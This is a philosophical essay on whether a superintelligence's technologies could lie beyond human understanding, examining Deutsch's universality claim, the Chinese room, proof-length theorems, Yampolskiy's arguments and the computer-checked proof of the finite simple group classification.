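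Rees thinks there may be concepts that no amount of extra hardware would let us grasp. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch replies that if Rees means speed and memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper long have. If Rees means something else, Deutsch thinks he is in effect claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. Deutsch says that if we are willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain, we had no need to give up the myth of Persephone, with which the Greeks explained the seasons.

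This is sensible advice to scientists, since declaring a hard problem beyond human minds explains nothing. But a technology could be beyond our minds and still have an explanation. Dogs cannot understand cars, and that does not make cars supernatural. If several superintelligences explained a device to one another and used the explanation to build better versions, the device would be explicable even if no human could follow the explanation. Deutsch can answer that dogs have no explanations at all, but then his case rests on the difference between humans and dogs, and the charge of supernaturalism adds nothing to it.

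### From running programs to understanding explanations

Turing (1950) described digital computers as machines that could do anything a human clerk could do by following fixed rules. So a patient clerk with enough paper could run any program, including one that designed a superintelligence's devices. It is less clear that the clerk would understand the devices, and some would attribute the understanding to the clerk's notebook instead.

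Another, simpler problem is that computational universality is too common to explain understanding. A large enough Game of Life can carry out any computation, but nobody thinks the grid understands anything. Deutsch himself told Walker that people can program a universal machine to speak any language, but none comes built in. The hard part is creating the knowledge that goes into the program.

Readers of the blog that published Egan's remarks made similar points. One observed that earthworms also have neurons and sensors, so the same reasoning suggests that they could in theory understand us. Another noted that the chess program Rybka is about 400 points stronger than Chessmaster on the Elo rating scale, enough to score about ten points in every eleven games between them. Both programs run on the same hardware, so the difference has nothing to do with what the hardware can compute.

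Deutsch would accept much of this, and he concludes from it that an ape could in principle have a fully human intellect. He told Patel that this would require intricate changes to the ape's neurons to transfer the program of a human mind, since teaching would not be enough. He thinks doing this would be highly immoral, but he guesses that it is possible, because although apes have far less memory than humans, humans never use all of theirs at once.

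If he is right about apes, universal hardware does not rule out closure. An ape's brain could run a mind that understands quantum theory, but no ape will learn quantum theory from a teacher. A technology could be closed to us in principle in the same way, because rewiring a brain does not count as teaching or as an external aid. Perhaps a human brain with enough extra memory could be rewired to run the mind of a superintelligence, very slowly, but it would not follow that anyone could teach a human what that mind knows.

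Deutsch's arguments about hardware therefore leave the main question open. The answer depends on what he calls software, the ideas and ways of thinking that a brain already runs, and on how far these can take a person who starts with an ordinary human mind. He believes they can take a person anywhere, because humans are creative. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), he says that all learning is a creative act by the learner, so a teacher cannot simply install an idea. The reach of human creativity therefore matters even more, since a superintelligence that wanted to teach us would have to rely on it too.

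In his conversation with Walker, Deutsch also describes a mind with limited reach. He imagines a machine built in 1900 to find better ways of generating electricity. Nobody then would have expected the answer to involve the properties of the uranium atom. If its builders had made it incapable of thinking of uranium, it would never have invented nuclear power, and eventually it would have stopped making progress. Deutsch uses this example to argue that nobody can know in advance which subjects a creative machine will need to think about. But the machine could have universal hardware and still be unable to discover a real technology, so Deutsch needs a reason to think that evolution did not build us with a similar gap.

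### A theorem, a conjecture or a definition?

The existence of universal Turing machines is a theorem. Deutsch has also proved that if quantum theory is true, a universal quantum computer can perform any computation that any physical object can. He does not claim to have proved anything similar about minds. When an interviewer in *The Deutsch Files III* mentioned a journalist who thought he had, Deutsch replied that nobody can prove things about artificial general intelligence without a theory of what it is. The same presumably applies to human intelligence, which has no agreed theory either.

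Explanatory universality sometimes sounds more like a definition. Naval suggests in the same interview that people can connect any idea with any other because they are universal. Deutsch agrees and says that being able to get to any idea and criticise it is "really what we mean by being universal". Universal explainers can then reach every explanation by definition, but we still have to find out whether humans are universal explainers.

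Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* quotes Deutsch as also saying that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery." He was talking about consciousness, which he says is eminently worth understanding, so a permanent failure to understand it would count against him. Without a commitment like that, the word "worth" could make his claim impossible to refute, because we could always decide that a lasting mystery hadn't been worth understanding.

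In the article, the journalist John Horgan says Deutsch contradicts himself by wanting science to solve the deepest mysteries and also never run out of them. But these goals seem compatible. The discovery that DNA carries inherited traits answered an old question and raised a new one, about how cells read DNA. Science could continue this way indefinitely, with each question eventually answered.

The remaining claim, that an ordinary human mind can come to understand any explanation, is a conjecture. Deutsch is fairly open about this. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he says it is his guess that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer, as people are. He allows that other levels of universality are conceivable, but tentatively assumes there are none because he knows of no plausible argument for them. The conjecture has some support. People have explained many things that once seemed hopeless,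 and nobody can point to a known explanation that no trained human can follow. But this support is much weaker than the support for computational universality, where we can write down the machine and check that it works.

### Adults who cannot read a form

In his main objection, Patel says that about 21 to 24 per cent of Americans fall in the lowest level of the National Adult Literacy Survey, and so can't find the expiry date on a driver's licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asks whether these adults could explain quantum computing. If they couldn't, then not all humans are universal explainers.

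Deutsch replies that brain damage does leave some people unable to do even what an ape can do. But he thinks 24 per cent of the population is far too many for a hardware fault, so the explanation must be software. His friend Brett Hall often says he would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Deutsch's relatives, a couple of generations ago, had to migrate to a very alien place and soon spoke languages they had never wanted to learn. Learning to read forms may be similar, and learning quantum computing may take a larger change of the same kind. Someone who thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear instead of logic would have to learn much of a new culture as well as a language.

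Patel objected that if people simply choose not to acquire these skills, it is mysterious that they also accept worse-paid jobs and do worse on tests. He added that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, close to the correlation between one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere. He suggested that IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, in some way that nobody has thought to measure, and that adults might treat identical twins alike without knowing why.

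Deutsch's answer about twins is weak, because an unknown and unmeasured cause could explain away almost any result. His inference from the 24 per cent figure is also weak, because short-sightedness, a fault in the eye, is at least that common in many countries.

But Patel's evidence does not establish a ceiling either. As the psychologist Steven Pinker explained to Walker, heritability measures how closely differences within a group of people match their genetic differences. It does not measure the intelligence of any one of them. If genes only made some people learn more slowly than others, twins could still have very similar scores. A few centuries ago most Europeans could not read. Nearly all of their descendants can, and genes cannot have changed enough in that time to explain it. I therefore think Deutsch has the better argument about driver's licences, but it is much less certain that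 everyone who can learn to read a licence could also learn quantum computing.

In the summary of his essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, Patel complains that Deutsch cannot explain "why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid." On the podcast he described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto a door handle to open the door, though it has never seen another animal do this. The cat seems to have had an idea and tested it. If a cat can have limited creativity, human creativity might also be limited, but with a higher limit.

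Deutsch thinks the cat has no creativity. Its genes contain a sophisticated program for jumping onto branches, and the same program works on door handles. Another cat in the same situation would do the same thing. People telling a campfire story about a wolf need far less sophisticated programming than the wolf does, but they are creating something. So Deutsch treats creativity as all or nothing, while Patel thinks it comes in degrees. Patel's view leaves more room for some explanations being closed to us, since humans might have too little creativity to find them all.

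### Whether a mind could notice its own blind spots

No human could give an example of an idea that no human can think, so we would have no examples of explanations closed to us even if there were many. This weakens the best evidence for Deutsch's conjecture, which is the lack of any known exception.

We can detect a gap in our understanding without knowing what would fill it. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it. Nobody notices it in daily life, but anyone can find it by closing one eye and moving a coin slowly sideways until it disappears. Similarly, Deutsch's machine of 1900 could not think of uranium, but it might notice that certain rocks fogged photographic plates in the dark and that none of its theories explained why. A persistent puzzle may therefore be a sign of a blind spot, but it may also mean that nobody has had the right idea yet, and the people facing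 the puzzle would find the two hard to tell apart.

A commenter on *Interview with Greg Egan* suggested a different way to rule out blind spots, taken from the philosopher Donald Davidson. The argument is that if aliens think at all, we must be able to translate their thoughts, given enough time. Davidson reasoned, roughly, that if we could not translate any of a supposed language, we would have no grounds for calling it a language. But technology could supply those grounds. If one machine sent another a long string of symbols, and the second machine then built a working device that it could not build before, we would have good evidence that the symbols meant something, even if we could not translate any of them.

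A superintelligence would also let us test Deutsch's conjecture directly. It could try to teach people how its inventions work, then ask them to predict the effect of changing a part. If large numbers of able people failed for decades, with every aid available, the conjecture would seem much less plausible. If they kept succeeding, it would seem more plausible, though a later invention could still be an exception.

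### Whether an upgraded human still counts

Deutsch's argument allows people to add memory, speed and new pieces of brain. Fourmilab's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* goes further and includes "our own intellectually transcendent" descendants among the tools with which humans could explain everything. This makes universality much easier to defend, but it changes the question. If a species understood whatever its descendants understand, our fish ancestors of four hundred million years ago understood calculus. Similarly, rebuilding a dog's brain piece by piece until it could do algebra would not show that dogs can do algebra.

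People seem to be able to use some aids and still count as human for the purposes of this question. A person with a notebook can keep track of more but has the same concepts as before. An implant that only held more items in mind, or sped up every thought equally, would be like a very convenient notebook, so its owner would still count as human.

An implant might instead give people a concept they could never have learned without it. They would understand a technology that depended on the concept, but could not explain it to anyone without the implant. That technology would be closed in principle to humans as they are now, even if anyone could have the operation. Deutsch expects that no such implant will ever be necessary, but his argument that people could build one does not support that expectation.

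## The argument from limits of time and memory

Egan may be right that a human with enough patience and a large enough notebook could come to understand anything, but understanding some technologies may still take more time and memory than any human has. Those who make this argument usually accept that brains and computers are universal. They think this does little to settle the question, because a universal machine is assumed to have unlimited time and memory.

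Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, makes this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He writes that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation, but that no such ant will ever exist. Even if one did, he adds, the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

His remark about notebooks would still apply if time and paper were unlimited. It is related to an old dispute about whether a person who follows instructions understands the result.

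### The man in the Chinese room

In 1948 Turing described a chess program for a "paper machine", a list of instructions in plain English for a person to carry out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, the person would not need to know how to play chess, or even that the game existed. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle similarly imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English for manipulating them. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle understands no Chinese, but by following the rules he passes out answers so good that the people outside think somebody in the room speaks it.

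Searle concluded that no computer understands anything merely by running a program, since he did everything in the room that a computer does. The most common objection, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the "systems reply". Its supporters accept that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but they think the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and still not know what any of the symbols meant.

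Searle and most of his critics agree that the man in the Chinese room does not understand Chinese. Whether the whole system does is a separate dispute that we do not need to settle, because the question here is what a human can understand. If a person ran a superintelligence on paper, the simulated mind might understand a new device and even write out the design, but the person still would not understand it. Someone who understood the device could work out what would happen if one part failed, while the person running the simulation would have to ask it and go back to following rules.

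So being able to simulate a superintelligence does not mean that humans can understand everything it understands. But Egan was thinking of aliens who tell us what they know, and a notebook can help us follow an explanation. A student who fills a notebook while working through a textbook understands each line as she writes it, and uses her notes only as reminders. Whether a superintelligence could teach us this way depends on how many steps its explanation has and how much we must keep in mind at each step.

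### The cost of doing it by hand

Suppose a computation takes a trillion (10¹²) steps and a person does one step every second without stopping. A year contains about 31.56 million seconds, so the computation would take the person about 31,700 years.

The figure of 10¹² is an illustration, but a plausible one. A language model produces text in tokens, each usually a word or part of one. As a rule of thumb, it does about two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) that it uses. A model that used 500 billion parameters would therefore need about 10¹² operations per token. If a superintelligence needed the same number and reasoned for a million tokens before proposing a design, a person simulating it at one operation per second would take about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

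More people could do the steps faster. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium and spend four hours doing small sums on binary numbers and passing on the results. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. At one step a second, they would have done about 20 million steps, and 10¹² steps would take them almost 23 years. If the steps could be shared out perfectly, everyone alive today could do 10¹² in about two minutes, but none of them would understand the result.

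*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) uses the same consideration to object to Searle's Chinese room argument. It argues that the man in the room would take far too long to reply for anyone outside to mistake him for a Chinese speaker, so the scene Searle describes could never happen. The paper assumes that his rule book is an enormous table of questions and answers. A better program could avoid the table, but a person running it by hand would still be far too slow.

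People can understand an invention without repeating all the thinking that led to it. A good explanation leaves out the failed attempts, and a learner may then be limited more by memory than by speed of thought.

### How much a mind can hold at once

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. Later experiments that prevented people from rehearsing or grouping the items gave lower figures, and a common estimate now is three to five items.

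An item can be large, though. Hardly anyone can hear the digits 149162536496481 once and repeat them. It is easy once you notice they are the squares of the numbers from 1 to 9, written one after another. Psychologists call this chunking. Strong chess players can look at a position from a real game for a few seconds and then set it up again from memory, because they see familiar groups of pieces. When the pieces are placed at random, they do only slightly better than beginners.

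People understand machines with thousands of parts by chunking. An engineer who designs a refrigerator can treat the compressor as one item, and think about its valves and pistons only when one of them matters. But chunking works only where there is a pattern to find. Fifteen digits drawn at random would have no description like "the first nine squares", and a person would have to learn them by repetition.

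### An idea that takes 100,000 pages

A participant in an online discussion of AI risk suggested what an idea beyond human understanding might look like. The idea would be useful but take 100,000 pages to write down. Nobody could understand any page without holding most of the others in working memory, and there would be no useful shorter version.

Length alone would be a minor obstacle, since someone who read for eight hours a day at two minutes a page would finish in about 14 months. The dependence between pages is more serious, because human working memory could not hold even one page word for word.

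The usual reply is that people can write down what they cannot remember. Another participant remarked that he could not remember a 20-digit number but could derive most of classical physics, and that remembering differs from understanding. Writing things down works even when everything depends on everything else. For example, in a system of a thousand equations that each contain the same thousand unknowns, no single equation determines any unknown. But a person can use one equation to remove an unknown from each of the others, and repeat this until one unknown is left. No step involves more than two equations. The method takes about n³/3 multiplications for n equations, so a thousand equations would take someone about ten years at one multiplication a second. With 100,000 equations, one for each page, it would take about ten million years.

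Paper can therefore turn some problems that seem to require an enormous memory into problems that require only an enormous amount of time. A person who solved one this way would know that the answer was correct and could use it, which may be enough for representational access. But she might not understand the answer, because she might never see why the unknowns had the values they did.

People also reply that humans build higher-level concepts. Nobody could understand an operating system printed out as ones and zeros, but programmers can translate the digits into instructions, group the instructions into procedures, and name the procedures after what they do. The conjecture rules this out by stipulating that no shorter version of the idea exists. Such ideas may well exist, since most long strings of symbols have no shorter description, but this doesn't show that many useful inventions are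 like that. The stipulation is also hard to verify in any real case, because an idea with no shorter version in the concepts people have now may have a very short one in concepts they could learn.

### Short proofs and enormous ones

Logicians have proved that the right concepts can shorten an argument by almost any amount. Mathematicians can do arithmetic at different levels. The most basic, Peano arithmetic, deals only with whole numbers. The next also deals with sets of numbers, the one after that with sets of those sets, and so on. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that each move up a level shortens some proofs enormously. For any rule for calculating one number from another, however fast the results grow, some theorem has a proof of k steps at the higher level, while its shortest proof at the lower level has more steps than the rule gives for k.

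Gödel never proved his claim, as Buss (2021) points out in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. Other logicians later proved versions that measure a proof's length in symbols instead of steps. Buss (1994) gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's original version in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*.

A simple example needs only one extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction. A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros. Let G be the statement "G has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols." If G had such a proof, G would be false, and this could be proved in Peano arithmetic by checking the proof. Both G and its opposite would then be provable there. So if Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction, G has no such proof and is therefore true.

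That argument takes only a few lines, but it assumes that Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction, which Peano arithmetic cannot itself prove. Adding this assumption as an axiom gives a system with a short proof of G. Peano arithmetic can also prove G, by checking that no string of fewer than a googolplex symbols is a proof of G. But any proof of G in Peano arithmetic must have at least a googolplex symbols, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

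G looks like a trick, because it is about its own proofs. The philosopher George Boolos found a plainer example, which he called a curious inference. It uses a function f that follows three rules:

f(x, 1) = 2

f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2

f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))

The rules make f(1, y) equal to 2y and f(2, y) equal to 2ʸ. f(3, y) is a tower of y twos, each the exponent of the one below, so f(3, 4) is 65,536 and f(3, 5) has 19,729 digits. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

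Suppose that the number 1 has some property, and that whenever a number has the property, so does the next number. Then f(5, 5) has it too, because we can reach f(5, 5) by counting up from 1. But a reasoner who could only apply the rule one number at a time would need a proof of roughly f(5, 5) steps. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, note that nobody could write that proof down in this universe.

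Boolos's short proof uses one new concept. Call a property inductive if 1 has it and, whenever a number has it, the next number does too. Boolos shows that f(1, y) has every inductive property whenever y is a number we can reach by counting. He then shows that if this is true of one row of f, it is true of the next. Applying this step four times leads from row 1 to row 5, so f(5, 5) has every inductive property, including the one we started with.

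In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave the problem to programs that search for proofs automatically. The programs could not solve it without help. The researchers then added two definitions, one of "inductive" and one that applied it to the values of f. With these, several programs worked out the intermediate results themselves and found short proofs. The program E needed only a few milliseconds for a version that combined the two definitions into one.

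The programs could never have completed the search without the concept, but they finished almost at once when they had it. This is good evidence for the reply that people build higher-level concepts. It also suggests how a superintelligence could be far ahead of us and still be understandable to us. It might have concepts that greatly shorten explanations that are hopelessly long in ours, and it might be able to teach us those concepts.

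Gödel's theorem about proof lengths compares systems whose axioms and rules never change. People can adopt new axioms, so the theorem does not show that humans are stuck in a weak system while a superintelligence reasons in a strong one. Logicians also had to be able to follow the short proofs to find these examples. Charlesworth (2019) makes a related point in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* about Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. That theorem would apply to human reasoning only if humans never made mistakes and reasoned only by formal rules, and experiments contradict both assumptions. Applying the theorem about proof lengths to people would also require them to stick to one set of formal rules.

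However, people need a reason to believe a new axiom. Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction because they have a clear idea of the whole numbers it describes. Suppose a superintelligence offered an axiom that cut the explanation of a device from a million pages to ten. People could follow the ten pages and build the device, but if their only reason to accept the axiom was that the device worked, they would not know why the theory was true.

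### Yampolskiy's impossibility results

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a shortage of time is not the only obstacle to understanding advanced AI. He defends two claims. Unexplainability means that some of an advanced AI's decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for some of its decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

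Yampolskiy's two main arguments start from theorems. The first is about compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. No such method can shorten more than about one string in 500 by ten digits or more. Yampolskiy treats an explanation as a compressed copy of a decision and the model that produced it, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation simpler than the model itself.

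The theorem is certain, but a decision by an AI is not a random string, and Yampolskiy does not identify any decision that cannot be compressed. Explanations also don't have to reproduce the whole model. He describes a program that weighs a hundred facts about each mortgage applicant, and argues that an explanation mentioning only one or two of them would be inaccurate because the others also contributed. But if the program refuses everyone who has no income, whatever the other 99 facts are, then "the applicant has no income" is a short and entirely accurate explanation of such a refusal. Other refusals may have no such explanation. The theorem does not establish how many, so people would have to examine the program to find out.

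Yampolskiy's other argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He maps decisions onto mathematical conjectures and explanations onto proofs. Since some true conjectures have no proof, he infers that some decisions are fundamentally unexplainable. He gives no reason to think that any real decision corresponds to an unprovable statement, and he concedes that the mapping may not preserve what the decision is about. When a program reaches a decision, the record of its steps is a proof that it reaches that decision. The record might be far too long for anyone to read, but the incompleteness theorem does not concern the length of proofs. A superintelligence that reasoned in the same system could not prove the unprovable statements either.

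He also quotes his earlier argument that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it could never fully understand a mind with many more. This does mean that nobody could have a separate thought for each state of the larger mind, but people seldom understand things that way. For example, a child could understand how a mileage counter with a hundred digits works, even though it would have more possible readings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

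The rest of Yampolskiy's case relies on analogies. He notes that parents simplify when a five-year-old asks where babies come from, and that universities select students with tests. He thinks it would be easier for us to explain quantum physics to a four-year-old raised by wolves than for a superintelligence to explain some of its decisions to the cleverest human. These comparisons support his conclusion only if the gap between a superintelligence and us is like the gap between adults and small children. He also predicts that people could not understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. But IQ measures how people compare with each other, and no test assigns a score to a concept.

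Finally, he compares humans to finite automata and superintelligences to more powerful machines, but grants that humans belong to the same class as superintelligent machines "given infinite time". This concession is hard to reconcile with his statement that some decisions will never be explainable even in principle. His claim about what humans can understand in practice is much more plausible. A machine that held a trillion items in memory at once might well give accurate explanations that no human would ever finish reading.

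### Whether the difference matters

An explanation that would take people billions of years to finish may be as useless to them as one that relies on a concept they cannot grasp. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that differences in the time or memory a task requires can be so large that we should treat them as differences in kind, such as the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

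He also shows that something can be possible in principle but not in practice. A computer could pass for a human in conversations up to a given length by using a finite table that lists every possible conversation, with a suitable reply at each point. But the number of entries doubles with every extra bit of conversation. For an exchange of 300 bits, about 40 typed characters, the table would need around 10⁹⁰ entries, far too many to store. The claim that people could understand anything with a large enough notebook may likewise be true only in principle.

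Prime numbers provide a gentler example. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has nearly 13 million digits. A simple program would eventually find the next prime after it, but mathematicians would not say that they know that prime. Aaronson suggests that the difference between the two primes is efficiency. There is a fast way to get the digits of the first from the expression 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, but no fast way that is sure to get the digits of the second from the phrase "the next prime". We could similarly say that a person does not understand something if their only method for understanding it would take a trillion years, because they will not live long enough to finish.

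Faster computers help with some problems much more than others. Solving 100,000 simultaneous equations would take a person ten million years, but a computer that did 10¹² operations a second would need less than six minutes, because the work grows only as the cube of the number of equations. If each part added to a problem doubled the work, a computer a billion times faster could handle only about 30 more parts. The main distinction computer scientists draw is between work that grows as a fixed power of a problem's size and work that grows exponentially. For our purposes, this distinction is often more useful than the one between finite and infinite time, because we can use it to judge whether better equipment is likely to help.

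A problem that takes exponential time or memory with one approach may take far less with another, so the exponential requirement doesn't show that humans are unable in principle to understand the solution. The proof of Boolos's inference, for example, was impossibly long until somebody defined the right property. The possibility of a shorter explanation matters to scientists deciding whether to spend ten years looking for one, though it doesn't help people who must decide this year whether to switch on a superintelligence's machine.

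## The argument from tools, shared work and machine checking

Boolos's impossibly long proof became short once he had the right definition. Definitions are only one of the aids people think with, and Boudry and colleagues argue that the limits of an unaided brain are a poor guide to what people can understand with such aids.

People can also combine aids to thought. One person can write down an equation, another can program a computer to solve it, and someone else can plot the results and notice an unexpected pattern. Twenty aids would give more than a million combinations (2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575). Most of these would be useless, but people keep inventing new aids, so nobody can list everything that humans might come to understand.

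Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens noticed that humans had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time or quantum theory. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but physicists now use both theories. The aliens were right about the brain, but their prediction failed because they left out tools that did not exist yet.

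This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that some subjects are beyond human understanding just because our minds evolved on the savanna. But Boudry and colleagues chose two subjects that people went on to understand, so we can't use the story to estimate how many subjects people will never understand.

They expect progress to keep getting harder rather than reach an absolute limit. The physicist Max Planck expected the same when he wrote that each advance in science made the next one harder and required more division of labour. But enough difficulty can stop people almost as effectively as an absolute limit.

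### Quantum mechanics as a test case

Boudry and colleagues test their view on quantum mechanics, perhaps the theory most notorious for being impossible to make sense of. In this theory, giving something a second way to happen can make it less likely, which is never true in everyday life. Each way has an amplitude, a number that may be negative or complex (meaning it may involve the square root of −1). Physicists add the amplitudes, then square the size of the result to get a probability.

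Suppose a photon, a particle of light, can reach a detector by two routes, with amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2. The amplitudes add up to 0, so the photon never arrives. If someone blocks one route, the remaining amplitude is 1/2 or −1/2, and squaring either gives a probability of 1/4 that the photon arrives. Anyone who can add and multiply fractions can do this calculation, but it is much harder to say what an amplitude is. Physicists can make the same predictions without amplitudes by using Wigner functions, but these contain something like negative probabilities.

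So humans have representational access to the quantum world. Boudry and colleagues argue that people can also gain some imaginative understanding of it, mostly through metaphors. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, which Newton had explained with a cannonball fired from a mountaintop, so one metaphor can build on another. Teachers start with the solar-system picture, then show students where it fails. The comparison with waves stays useful for longer. Under the uncertainty principle, a particle cannot have both an exact position and an exact momentum. This is easier to accept once you know that a very short burst of sound has no exact pitch. Beginners have to trust the mathematics, but experts can often sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why.

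A new notation may make difficult theories easier to learn. *High schoolers excel at Oxford quantum course using pictorial mathematics* (2025) describes a pilot course that taught quantum theory through diagrams. The researchers picked 54 British pupils at random from 734 volunteers, who did not need any advanced mathematics. On an exam of graduate-level questions, 82 per cent passed and 48 per cent got a distinction. The volunteers were presumably keener than most teenagers, and the researchers' affiliations include Quantinuum, a quantum computing company. Even so, if schoolchildren can pass such an exam, some of the theory's difficulty must come from its usual notation.

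Quantum mechanics is therefore a bad example of closure. It is also only moderate evidence about what a superintelligence could invent, because humans developed the theory, so some human could take each step. A superintelligence might reach a theory by steps that no human could take, and it would have to find an easier route before it could teach us.

### Who has to prove what

Boudry and colleagues also try to shift the burden of proof. They say that anyone who declares something a permanent mystery must show that no combination of aids, including ones nobody has invented yet, could bring us closer to solving it. McGinn, for example, would have to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works and why the two do not fit, even though he considers consciousness beyond human knowledge.

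The demand is fair to McGinn, who names one problem and says that humans will never solve it, but less fair to someone who only thinks that some technologies are probably beyond human understanding. People can have good reason to believe that an example exists without being able to identify one. London has millions of inhabitants and nobody has a million hairs on their head, so at least two Londoners must have the same number of hairs, although nobody could say which two. Boudry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the philosopher Uriah Kriegel holds a more consistent view than McGinn's, because he does not claim to know why we cannot solve the mysteries.

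Optimists also bear a burden of proof, because the claim that the right aids would make every technology understandable depends on aids that nobody has seen. Boudry and colleagues make a weaker claim. They grant that parts of reality may remain beyond human understanding and say only that it is too early to conclude that they will. This seems right, but it leaves open how likely such limits are.

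### A proof that nobody has read

Much of their optimism depends on groups understanding what individuals cannot. Mathematicians have tested this idea severely with the classification of finite simple groups.

A group is a collection of transformations in which doing any two in a row gives a transformation in the collection, and each can be undone by one in the collection. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. There are 24 because any of the cube's 6 faces can end up on top in any of 4 orientations. Finite groups can be broken down into "simple" groups, much as whole numbers can be broken down into primes. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups. It has several infinite families and 26 exceptions, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

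The theorem that classifies the finite simple groups can be stated in one sentence, but its proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Most of the proof shows that the list of groups is complete. Scientific American (2015) reported that perhaps only four living people understood the proof, and they were aged 66 to 71. One of them, Ronald Solomon, had studied it for his whole career and said, "I don't know that anyone has read everything."

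One determined person could read the whole proof in seven and a half years, at a page an hour for 2,000 hours a year, but reading it may not be enough to understand it. The historian Alma Steingart, in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, found that mathematicians passed on many of the techniques in conversation, and that the printed proofs served as a kind of shorthand for people who already knew those techniques.

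The mathematicians may have understood the proof together. According to Habgood-Coote's *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, a group can know an answer when its members know the parts and the whole answer is available for the group to act on. This standard is sensible, but a group can easily be wrong about whether it meets it. Daniel Gorenstein, who had organised much of the work, declared the proof finished in 1981. Lipton's *A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018) recounts that mathematicians then found the analysis of one class, the "quasithin" groups, to be incomplete, and that the gap stayed open until 2004. For part of that time, people thought that somebody else had the missing piece.

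Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023) conclude in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* that any good account of how people know the classification theorem must be social. If so, that knowledge is vulnerable to failures in the group that holds it. Specialists can each assume that another has checked the awkward part, or die before passing on what they know.

On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete, computer-checked version of the proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The agents rewrote the proof in about 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They found many errors in the published articles, mostly minor ones such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Axiom lists 34 departures from the published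 record as noteworthy. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives a different count, 96 minor errors in 47 papers, and reports that independent experts are satisfied with Axiom's work.

The largest problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on a false assertion. The theorem is true, and Axiom supplied a new proof. Michael Aschbacher, one of the four experts, had warned in *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs* (2005) that nobody can write out a very long argument without making mistakes.

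Mathematicians now have a much better reason to believe the classification. They also have a paper about the new proof and will have a list of errors to learn from. But nobody had to learn the whole argument to produce the Lean version, and people are unlikely to learn it by reading that version. Looking at every line would take more than four years at one line a second for eight hours a day.

### When the tool has taken over the understanding

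The view that humans can understand anything with enough scaffolding becomes trivial if scaffolding includes every kind of computer. A superintelligence running on a computer would then be scaffolding, so humans who owned one would count as understanding whatever it understood. An aid should count as scaffolding only if it enables some people, individually or together, to explain the thing themselves.

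A climate model passes this test because scientists chose the equations and know what each one represents. They can change how the model treats clouds, run it again and explain most of the difference in the results. A neural network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs does not pass so easily. Nesterov (2026) notes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that anybody can now train one, but no human can look at its matrices and explain how the curves and colours distinguish the two animals. People rely on a computer for the arithmetic in both cases, but with the neural network they also rely on it for what we would normally call knowing the difference.

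Many tools fall somewhere in between. If meteorologists replaced their equations with a neural network that made better forecasts, they would have fewer explanations. They might reasonably think this was a good exchange, but the network would not have extended human understanding.

A computer that checks proofs takes over the work of making sure they contain no mistakes. People can hand over this work and still try to understand the proofs, but they can also not bother.

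### How a proof assistant works

Proof assistants such as Lean depend on a definition of proof that Nesterov traces to the mathematician David Hilbert. Under this definition, a proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, "A" and "if A, then B". A clerk could check such a list without knowing what the statements were about.

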